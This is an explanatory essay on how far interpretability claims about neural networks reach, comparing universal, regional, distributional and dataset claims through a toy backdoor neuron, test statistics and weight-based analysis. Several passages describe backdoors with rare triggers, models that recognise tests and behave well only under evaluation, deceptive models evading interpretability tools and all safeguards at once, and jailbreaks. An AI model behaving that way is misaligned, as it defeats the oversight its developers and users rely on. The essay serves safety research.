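# Interpretability claims that hold for all inputs and claims that hold only over a dataset

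## What a claim about a network can cover

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, from a few dozen in a toy example to hundreds of billions in a language model. Training adjusts those numbers automatically until the outputs score well on examples, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover that procedure by looking inside the network. It produces claims such as "this part of the network detects curves" or "this model has no backdoor". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that is switched on by a particular input pattern, called the trigger.

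Researchers usually check claims about a network on a finite collection of inputs, perhaps a few hundred prompts or a few thousand images. The network can receive far more inputs than that, so a claim may hold on every input tested and fail on others. Someone who wants to know how a model normally adds two numbers can accept rare exceptions, but someone who wants to rule out a backdoor cannot, because a backdoor changes the model's behavior only on rare inputs.

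### Weights, activations and explanations

A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes from an input, so they change with the input. The network computes in stages called layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats the input x as layer zero, a⁽⁰⁾ = x. Each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last layer gives the output. A neuron is a single unit within a layer. It typically multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. One common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

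In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by going through its inputs one at a time. But a programmer can reverse-engineer a program by reading its code, which is finite, and the weights are a finite description too. Olah also lists some ways around the problem: studying toy networks with few input dimensions, staying in the neighbourhood of one data point, or considering only realistic inputs. He doubts that the last helps much, since even realistic photographs vary in many ways, such as which objects enter the frame and from which side.

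An explanation of a network is a simpler description of what it computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, treats explanations as surrogate models, which are smaller models that give approximately the right answers to a chosen set of questions about the larger one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper, describes such simplification as "lossy", because it merges many small variables into a few large ones, yet accurate at the coarser level. Researchers often test an explanation by interfering with the network. In ablation, they replace a component's activity with another value, such as zero, its average, or its value on a different input, and observe how the output changes. If the output does not change, the component did not matter on the inputs tried.

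### The forms a claim can take

Let the input domain X be the stated set of inputs a claim is about, and let P(x) be a property that either holds or fails on input x. For example, P might be "the output is 0" or "the explanation and the network agree to within 0.1".

| Form | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | ∀x ∈ X: P(x) | P holds for every input in the domain |
| Regional claim | ∀x with dist(x, xⱼ) ≤ ε for some j: P(x) | P holds for every input within distance ε of the given points x₁, …, xₖ |
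| Distributional claim | Pr(P(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, or E[s(x)] ≥ b, for x drawn from D | P holds with high probability, or a score s is high on average, over a distribution D |
| Dataset claim | P(x₁) and … and P(xₙ) | P holds on each of n tested inputs |
| Existence claim | ∃x ∈ X: P(x) | there is an input for which P holds |

A regional claim is a universal claim with a small domain. A universal claim implies the regional, distributional and dataset claims whose inputs all lie inside its domain, but those claims do not imply the universal one. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes this point about its own definition of interpretability, which requires a user's simplified reasoning to match the model's for any input. It points out that agreement on the training samples does not guarantee agreement on unseen ones, and that guaranteeing it by brute force would require checking every possible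 configuration of the inputs.

### A neuron with one trigger

Take a neuron that reads 20 bits. Somebody has chosen a trigger for it, one particular string with eight 1s and twelve 0s. Let A be the number of 1s that an input has in the eight positions where the trigger has a 1, and B the number it has in the other twelve. The neuron computes

output = ReLU(A − B − 7).

On the trigger, A is 8 and B is 0, so the output is 1. Any other string has a smaller A or a larger B, so A − B is at most 7 and the output is 0. The neuron therefore responds to exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs.

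Suppose a tester who has not looked at the weights proposes that the neuron always outputs 0, and tries 10,000 random strings. Each draw misses the trigger with probability 1 − 1/1,048,576, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The claim is therefore almost certain to hold over the dataset. The tester would need about 727,000 draws for an even chance of hitting the trigger, and about 3.1 million for a 95 percent chance. Because random draws repeat, that second figure is three times the size of the whole domain, and going through the inputs in order would take fewer tests.

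The distributional claim is also true. Over uniformly random strings, the neuron outputs 0 with probability 0.999999, and its average output is about one millionth. The universal claim that it always outputs 0 is false. Whether the regional claim is true depends on the radius. If distance means the number of flipped bits, the trigger is eight flips from the all-zeros string, so the claim holds for all 137,980 strings within seven flips of all zeros and fails at a radius of eight.

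The tester chose the uniform distribution, and the distributional claim is only as good as that choice. Suppose the network's weights stay the same, but each position of the input independently matches the trigger with probability 0.9. The full trigger then appears with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent of the time. An adversary who knows the trigger can send it every time.

Someone who reads the weights doesn't need to sample inputs. The output depends on the input only through A − B, which takes 21 values, from −12 to 8, and only the value 8 gives a positive output. Checking 21 cases therefore covers a million inputs. With 200 bits instead of 20, testing every input would be hopeless, but the same argument would need only 201 cases. Trained networks rarely have such simple structure, since they have many layers and weights that nobody chose, but reducing the number of cases in this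 way is what makes a universal claim about a large domain conceivable.

How much a claim covers is separate from how well it has been established. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, such sequences, few enough to run them all, and the networks' accuracy averaged 0.9992. Running every sequence proves each network's average accuracy over a distribution, with no sampling error. But a network with an accuracy of 0.9992 still gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, and the average does not identify them.

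### Universal over which inputs

The claim "the neuron outputs 0 on every string with at most seven 1s" is universal and easy to prove, but it doesn't cover the trigger, which has eight 1s. Anyone can make a universal claim true by excluding the counterexamples from its domain, so the word "every" is uninformative until the domain is stated.

A claim proved for one domain can be false for a larger one. Over strings of bits, the neuron gives a nonzero output on exactly one input, the trigger. If each of its 20 inputs can instead be any number from 0 to 1, its output is ReLU(1 − d), where d is the total deviation from the trigger across all 20 positions. This is positive throughout a small region around the trigger, so the claim that only one input activates the neuron is false over the larger domain. The region fills 1/20! of the input space, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so random sampling would in practice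 never find it.

The property being claimed needs as much care as the domain. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods in software, argues in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. His example is a short function that finds the element before a given item in a list. The specification he wrote for it fails on the list [a, r, x, r], and he noticed only while checking the essay for errors.

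### Three questions that run together

A published explanation usually comes with a dataset, and readers tend to infer from that one dataset what data the researchers used to find the explanation, which inputs they claim it holds for, and which interventions on the network it should hold under. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers make such choices explicit by naming the behaviour and input distribution, the queries (including interventions) that the explanation should answer, and the scope of the claim.

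A claim can cover more inputs than the data that led to it. A researcher might notice the trigger neuron because of one odd input, then read its weights and prove a statement about all 1,048,576 inputs. But a huge dataset does not by itself support a claim about inputs outside it, and authors do not always observe this limit. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. Much of the overstatement came from causal verbs such as "encodes", but one recurrent pattern was stating a finding from a single distribution more generally. The study was a pilot, and grading claims by their verbs is a rough method, since some of those verbs are just conventional.

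An explanation of a network may hold for only some of its inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and compared its layers with simple algorithms. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had the full sum. In between, no informative algorithm fitted every input. For example, an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third fitted only some inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the explanation vary with the input, and measured its strength by how many inputs it explains. They found that the more inputs an explanation had to cover, the less faithful it was, meaning that it reproduced what the network does less closely.

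Their test of faithfulness also brings in interventions. They run the network on one input, overwrite part of its internal state with the state from a second input, and check whether the simple algorithm gives the same answer after the corresponding change. In the strict theory, the match must hold for each input b and each intervention i:

τ(Mᵢ(b)) = M*_ω(i)(δ(b)).

Here M is the network, M* is the algorithm, and δ, ω and τ translate inputs, interventions and resulting states from one to the other. The theory requires a match for every input and every intervention, but in practice researchers usually report the proportion of matches over a dataset of input pairs.

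An explanation can be right on every input and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of the trigger neuron, and its output is the larger of the two activations. "The output equals the activation of the first copy" is then true for all 2²⁰ inputs, but ablating the first copy would not remove the response to the trigger, because the second copy would still fire. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of a similar effect in real language models. When researchers ablate attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

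Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit's robustness to changes in inputs separately from its robustness to interventions. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a behaviour by itself. An input-robust circuit matches the full network, within a tolerance, at every point within ε of the given inputs, while everything outside the circuit stays at fixed values. A patching-robust circuit matches it on the given inputs alone, while the activations outside the circuit range over all the values that inputs from a stated region could produce. Neither definition includes the other. The gap between a claim about a dataset and a claim about a region can be large even for small networks. On images of handwritten digits, only about 19 percent of the circuits that the researchers selected by sampling inputs were input-robust.

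### Presence and absence

The claim "the neuron always outputs 0" can be refuted with a single string on which the neuron outputs something else, because the negation of a universal claim is an existence claim, which one example proves. Proving that the neuron always outputs 0 would require accounting for every possible string.

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His example was the multiplication circuit of his university's computer. It multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at 2¹⁴ per second would have taken about 30,000 years. He concluded that we cannot treat such a mechanism as a black box, and must use its internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, the others must work too. Wayne notes that on a small enough domain, testing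 every input does prove the absence of bugs.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, extend the asymmetry to neural networks, including one that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Formal verification checks whether any input in a given set violates a safety property. Webb and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a violation, using a sampling method for very rare events. If the method finds a violating input, the property is proven false. If it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate that the probability lies below some threshold. They treat a probability of exactly zero as equivalent to successful verification. This is correct for the 20-bit neuron under uniform sampling, because even one bad input has probability 1/1,048,576. It is not quite correct for continuous inputs, because a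 single bad point can exist even though its probability is zero.

A failed attempt at proof is only weak evidence that a claim is false. Wayne gives a case in which Dafny, a program verifier, correctly flagged one error but also warned about an empty list that could never occur, because it could not prove that the list was non-empty. So a search for a counterexample and a search for a proof can both fail, leaving the claim unresolved.

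In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* (1972), Dijkstra proposed developing a program and its proof of correctness together, so that programmers would write only programs they could prove correct. Ordinary training optimizes a network's outputs on examples and produces no such proof. Anyone who wants to make a claim about the network that holds for all inputs has to look for a proof after training, in a structure that no one designed to have one.

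## Which safety claims must hold for every input

Some safety claims don't need a proof. A company can use a random sample of ordinary traffic to verify that its model refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests in that traffic. But a sample can't establish that the model has no hidden trigger, although it might reveal one.

### Safety claims by form

| Claim | Form | What testing can do |
|---|---|---|
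| The model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in ordinary traffic | Distributional | Estimate the rate, with a known error |
| No input triggers a hidden behaviour | Universal over inputs | Refute it with one example |
| The model cannot help anyone make a pathogen | Universal over inputs and over ways of bringing out the capability | Refute it with one success |
| The model has no intention of deceiving its operators | Universal over inputs, and about internal reasoning | Refute it, if somebody recognises the deception |
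| The model contains a mechanism that detects curves | Existence claim about the model's parts | Support it by exhibiting the part |

A random sample of 10,000 harmful requests is enough to estimate a refusal rate near 99 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points, however many such requests the model receives. But some claims can be read as either distributional or universal. "The model does not give out bomb recipes" might mean that it rarely does so or that no prompt can ever make it do so.

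A claim that a model lacks a capability must cover more than prompts, because a user may also retrain the model. Elicitation is prompting or further training meant to bring out a capability that a model has but does not show. Let E be the set of elicitation methods that a user has the resources to use, and let s(Mₑ) be the model's average score on some dangerous tasks after method e. The claim is that s(Mₑ) stays below a threshold for every e in E. Each score is an average over tasks, but the claim is universal over methods, so testing five methods does not establish it for the others.

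The claim that a mechanism is present is the easiest of these to support, because one can point to the part of the model involved. But what that part does may depend on the data. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a sceptical essay, describes a neuron in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated it most strongly fitted a clear pattern in one dataset but were of entirely different kinds in another.

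### Attackers, recognised tests and heavy traffic

An attacker searches for the input on which a model does the most harm, whereas ordinary use causes the average harm over users' inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that calls for quantitative safety guarantees, gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, complains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) only empirically.

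Guarding against this threat doesn't strictly require a universal claim, because attackers can try only a limited number of inputs too. Someone who doesn't know the trigger of the 20-bit neuron needs as many guesses as the tester does. But whoever planted the trigger needs only one try, and millions of users can try many more prompts than a test team can.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it misbehaves only on inputs that look like real use, and every test input looks like a test, it will pass every test and the results will carry no information about its behaviour in deployment. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues think empirical evaluation will struggle to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing in order to pass, while pursuing other aims.

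According to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), models can already detect when they are being evaluated. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that it concludes the model is not being evaluated. Anthropic has addressed the same problem by intervening on Claude Sonnet's internals. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple activation steering worked better there than complex methods.

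Even without attackers or recognised tests, heavy traffic can turn a tiny failure rate into many failures. A model that fails once per million queries and answers a billion a day fails about 1,000 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. It would be a nuisance if the failures were rude replies, but a catastrophe if they were working recipes for a nerve agent.

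### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a distribution D, on which the model fails with unknown probability p, and sees no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

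p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons had claimed series of operations with no complications. The paper gives the rule for n above 30, where the approximation is good. At n = 30, the rule gives a limit of 10 percent, and the exact limit is 9.5 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

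A million tests without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per million, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that answers a billion queries a day. The true rate may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure, three times the number of queries the model answers in a day.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If graders miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. It assumes independent tests too, but a million prompts built from a hundred templates are not independent, since prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

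The bound covers only inputs drawn from D. If deployment inputs come from another distribution D′, the failure rate could be anything unless we know how much D′ differs from D. If no input is more than k times as likely under D′ as under D, then the failure rate is at most k times as large, and the bound becomes 3k/n.

A tester who runs a million uniformly random strings has a 39 percent chance of never hitting the neuron's trigger. Under the earlier shifted distribution, where each position matches with probability 0.9, the trigger is 1.8²⁰ times as likely, so k is about 127,000. The limit of 3 per million then rises to 38 percent, and the true rate is 12 percent. For inputs that D never produces, k is infinite and the bound rules nothing out.

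Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without an intervention. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions (the 95 percent upper confidence limit would be three). But human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and then the inference fails. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to make this problem worse, because its use will create unprecedented situations.

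### Arguments for worst-case understanding

Looking inside the model might establish a universal claim if sampling cannot. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in 2022. He distinguishes best-case transparency, which means picking a piece of a model and understanding it, from worst-case transparency, which means answering questions about the whole model. For example, "this neuron detects cats" is a best-case claim, but whether any neuron in the model detects cats is a worst-case question because answering "no" requires examining every neuron.

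Hubinger considers safety a worst-case property because it requires that no part of the model be dangerous. Researchers who understand most of a model might still miss deception in the remaining parts, or in the interactions between parts they do understand. This requirement covers every component of the model rather than every input. A model has a finite number of components, so a complete inspection might rule out a behaviour even on inputs that no tester could produce.

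Hubinger expects deceptive models to be very hard to inspect. Such a model might evade interpretability tools by rarely thinking about deception, or by resolving to behave well until something very strange happens. Tools that work only on honest models are not enough, since nobody could tell whether a given model was honest. He would therefore have developers use worst-case tools earlier, to stop the preconditions of deception from forming. These tools would have to keep working even when developers train a model against their output.

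Nanda used to see interpretability as the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he now objects that it cannot easily prove a negative. Researchers who find no deception in a model may have missed it, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model to be sure. He thinks people apply a double standard when they fault behavioural tests for not providing certainty but excuse interpretability, whose tools also make errors.

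One reader replied that understanding 99.9 percent of a model would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This is a good reply in principle, because developers would build a new model from understood parts instead of searching for something hidden. Nanda agreed that it might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers now use. But he doubted that it was practical, and he worried about what might emerge from a long tail of heuristics that each make sense alone. Another commenter estimated that existing explanations cover at most 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models that they address.

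AI Frontiers objects to the idea of a complete explanation for a different reason. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte. The essay argues that such compression loses the edge cases, where the risks often are.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research agenda that would answer this objection by bounding the effect of whatever an explanation leaves out. They borrow from renormalisation, a framework in physics for describing a system by its large-scale quantities while discarding fine detail in a controlled way. Let c be the coarse description of a network, f the discarded detail, and X some quantity that matters for safety. The guarantee they want can be written as

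|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε for all f and f′.

With such a bound, nobody would need to explain each edge case, because none could change X by more than ε. The paper sets out an agenda but does not derive such a bound for a trained network. Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic version reasonably achievable and treat the strict version as an ideal. A probabilistic bound, however, may not rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger.

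They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour. The trigger neuron is a plausible example, because a method that ranks components by average activity would discard it early.

### Combining partial evidence

Nanda thinks that no method, whether behavioural or internal, is likely to give highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people, where "highly reliable" tentatively means a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't argue that samples are good enough, and he shares Hubinger's view of what would be desirable, but he disagrees about what is attainable. He would combine many imperfect safeguards: reading a model's written reasoning, questioning several copies separately to find inconsistencies, setting traps that tempt it to misbehave, and using interpretability where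 it helps.

Some of these safeguards also rest on a weaker claim. A monitor that checks each query as it arrives has to be right only about the inputs it receives.

How much it helps to combine safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Three that each catch 90 percent of cases would together catch 99.9 percent if their failures were unrelated, but only 90 percent if they all missed the same cases. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for redundant sensors in a car. Safeguards against a deceptive model may fail together more often than a camera and a radar do, because the model might try to evade all of them at once. Nanda values interpretability partly because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests.

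He presents his pessimism as a tentative forecast, and says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI systems working on interpretability might achieve. In the meantime, his team has stopped aiming for complete understanding and instead does work it can check on current models.

The AI Frontiers essay is more dismissive and argues that a decade of mechanistic interpretability has yielded roughly nothing. For example, it cites Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity into separate features. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The essay recommends representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the mechanism behind them.

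That may well be more useful for steering models, but it doesn't provide the missing guarantee. A pattern of activity is a compressed description too, so the argument about edge cases still applies. When a reader asked Nanda whether the approach changed his forecast, he said he would be shocked if probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations) gave more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

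### Guarantees without understanding the network

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that do not depend on interpretability, so the network itself can remain opaque. Their design combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

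They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated searches for failing inputs are at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the search includes a measure of how much of the space it has not covered. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states its assumptions explicitly and can allow for errors in them. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least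 (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a fair answer, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If ε is 0.001, the lower bound falls to 37 percent after 1,000 steps.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that readers should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the essay's discussion that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be verified. Another participant also favoured designing code for verification but found the proposals Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic.

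Designers can make a system easier to verify by having it reject every input outside a narrow domain. A claim that holds for all inputs in that domain then covers every input the network will process. In the self-driving system that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, monitors check whether the assumed driving conditions still hold, and a simpler backup takes over when they don't.

Restricting the inputs a model accepts makes it less general. A gate that rejected every string with more than seven 1s would let us prove that the trigger neuron never fires on the accepted strings, but it would reject 87 percent of all strings. A general-purpose language model has a far larger domain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible prompts of just four tokens. A domain narrow enough for proofs would probably exclude most of what people use the model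 for.

Engineers can instead check the outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof is about the synthesiser rather than the AI, so the guarantee holds whatever prompt an AI received before it ordered the DNA. This works when a program can decide from the output alone whether it is acceptable, for instance by comparing a DNA sequence with a list of forbidden sequences. Harmful advice is much harder to define this way, because whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world that are not in the text.

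## Reading a computation from the weights

The trigger neuron was easy to analyse because its weights reduce to one short formula. Parts of some larger networks can be simplified in a similar way. Multiplying their weight matrices together gives tables of numbers that are the same for every input, so a researcher can describe much of the computation without choosing a dataset.

### Expanding a one-layer transformer

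A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the model converts the final vector into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Most transformers alternate attention layers, whose heads copy information from earlier positions, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies transformers that have only attention layers.

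Let tᵢ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. The matrix W_E embeds tokens, and W_U converts vectors into logits. Each head has a matrix W_V for reading from a position and a matrix W_O for writing to another. Multiplying out a one-layer model gives

logits(i) = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_heads Σ_{j≤i} A(i, j) · W_U W_O W_V W_E tⱼ.

The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can at best record which tokens tend to follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the second term, the product W_U W_O W_V W_E is the head's OV matrix, which gives the effect of each attended token on each logit. A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j:

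A(i, j) = softmaxⱼ(tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E tⱼ).

The matrix product that sits between the two token vectors is the QK matrix, which scores how strongly each token attends to each other token. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, so the attention shares are positive and add up to 1. Each entry in all these products is a virtual weight, which gives the direct effect of one token on another.

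| Part | Formula | Same for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | W_U W_E | Yes |
| OV matrix | W_U W_O W_V W_E | Yes |
| QK matrix | W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E | Yes |
| Attention pattern | softmax of the QK scores | No, it depends on all the tokens so far |
| Layer normalisation | division by the size of the activations | No |

The attention pattern depends on the whole text because the tokens share a fixed total of attention. A token with a score of 3 receives 91 percent of the attention if two other tokens score 0, but only 17 percent if a hundred others do. Elhage and colleagues handle this by imagining that the model runs twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with those patterns held fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, but the fixed patterns come from one particular text. The formulas above also leave out layer normalisation, which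 rescales the activations by a factor that varies with the input.

Some claims still hold for all inputs. A head's attention shares add up to 1, so its contribution to the logit for "bay" is a weighted average of numbers from one row of its OV matrix. Without layer normalisation, the contribution can't exceed the largest number in that row, whatever the text. The networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four integers also have a single attention layer and no MLP, which makes them good subjects for proofs.

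The weights can also reveal mistakes. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK matrix makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV matrix makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV matrix's effect does not depend on the current token, so the head must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models. A researcher can identify the flaw in the head without a text that contains either wrong phrase, though other heads might compensate for it.

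With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, where how it works is clear but nobody can keep all the contents in mind. A summary of the matrix is easier to grasp, but it may not hold for every token. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, which raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. The evidence was mainly their positive eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy. The eigenvalues therefore support a claim about copying on average, but checking a claim about every token requires the matrix itself.

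A second layer complicates the expansion because its heads attend based on what the first layer has written. This makes possible induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. But it also makes the second layer's attention scores depend on the first layer's attention patterns, which change with the text. The number of terms also grows, because the number of pairs of heads that can act in sequence rises with the square of the number of layers. Weight analysis is also open to ordinary mistakes, such as a bug in the researchers' matrix library that made one diagram understate how much the heads in their two-layer model interact.

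MLPs are a bigger obstacle because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and we can't extend the expansion through their nonlinear activation function.

### OV matrices in large models

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, computed OV matrices for six language models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B. They checked each head's matrix against 20 relations, such as country to capital. They classed a head as implementing a relation if the correct token, such as a country's capital, was among the highest-scoring tokens for at least 15 percent of the pairs. For most relations and models, they checked the top ten tokens.

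This describes the matrix without using any text, although somebody has to supply the list of pairs. Elhelo and Geva used prompts to test whether it also describes the running model. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores from the weights and what the heads produced was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. It was 0.67 for the relation between a word and its last letter, but fell to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. In another test, removing the heads that supposedly implement the capital relation cut accuracy on capitals from 97 percent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95 percent.

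Readings from the weights are informative, but they are not universal claims about what a head does. A head deep in a large model doesn't receive raw embeddings, because earlier layers have already changed the vectors. Its OV matrix, as computed from the embeddings, therefore describes its effect on inputs it may rarely get.

### Bilinear layers

Another approach is to replace the MLP with a layer that algebra can handle. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input:

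g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Many current language models use almost the same layer, but apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors.

Choose an output direction u, such as the one that raises the logit for the digit 3. Let wₐ and zₐ be the a-th rows of W and V, written as columns. The layer's output along u is then xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ uₐ wₐ zₐᵀ. Since x appears on both sides, replacing Q by the average of Q and its transpose changes nothing. This makes Q symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ. The output becomes

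xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢᵀx)².

Each term measures how well the input matches a pattern vᵢ, squares the result and multiplies it by λᵢ. Because of the square, the negative of a pattern counts as much as the pattern itself.

Take a neuron with two inputs that computes (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), or 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂². Its symmetric matrix has the rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2). The eigenvalues are 4.5, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −0.5, for the direction (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore

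2.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)².

For the input (3, −1), the original formula gives 5 × 1 = 5 and the new one gives 9 − 4 = 5. The two agree on every pair of real numbers because they are the same polynomial. The new one is easier to read because it shows that the neuron responds to the sum of its inputs and that their difference slightly inhibits it.

### A hidden rule and a hidden weakness

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a 2023 challenge in which contestants had to work out the rule used to label images of handwritten digits. The rule labelled an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had combined several methods and needed the dataset and a hint. The new method does not work on the challenge's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. They decomposed the difference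 between its "true" and "false" outputs and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the picture of the 1. The other eigenvalues were close to zero, and their eigenvectors seemed to come from overfitting.

This recovers a rule from weights alone, but the test was favourable. A squared match is large for both a picture and its negative, so a bilinear layer can express the rule almost directly. The researchers also knew the answer in advance.

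Their other image experiments didn't depend on a planted rule. In digit classifiers trained without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), the top eigenvectors put weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the images during training made these patterns look more like digits. Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to build masks that, when added to an image, make the network classify it as a chosen digit. Each mask activates one eigenvector while avoiding the other leading ones. They built the masks without any training or runs of the network, and the masks reduced accuracy much more than scrambled versions did.

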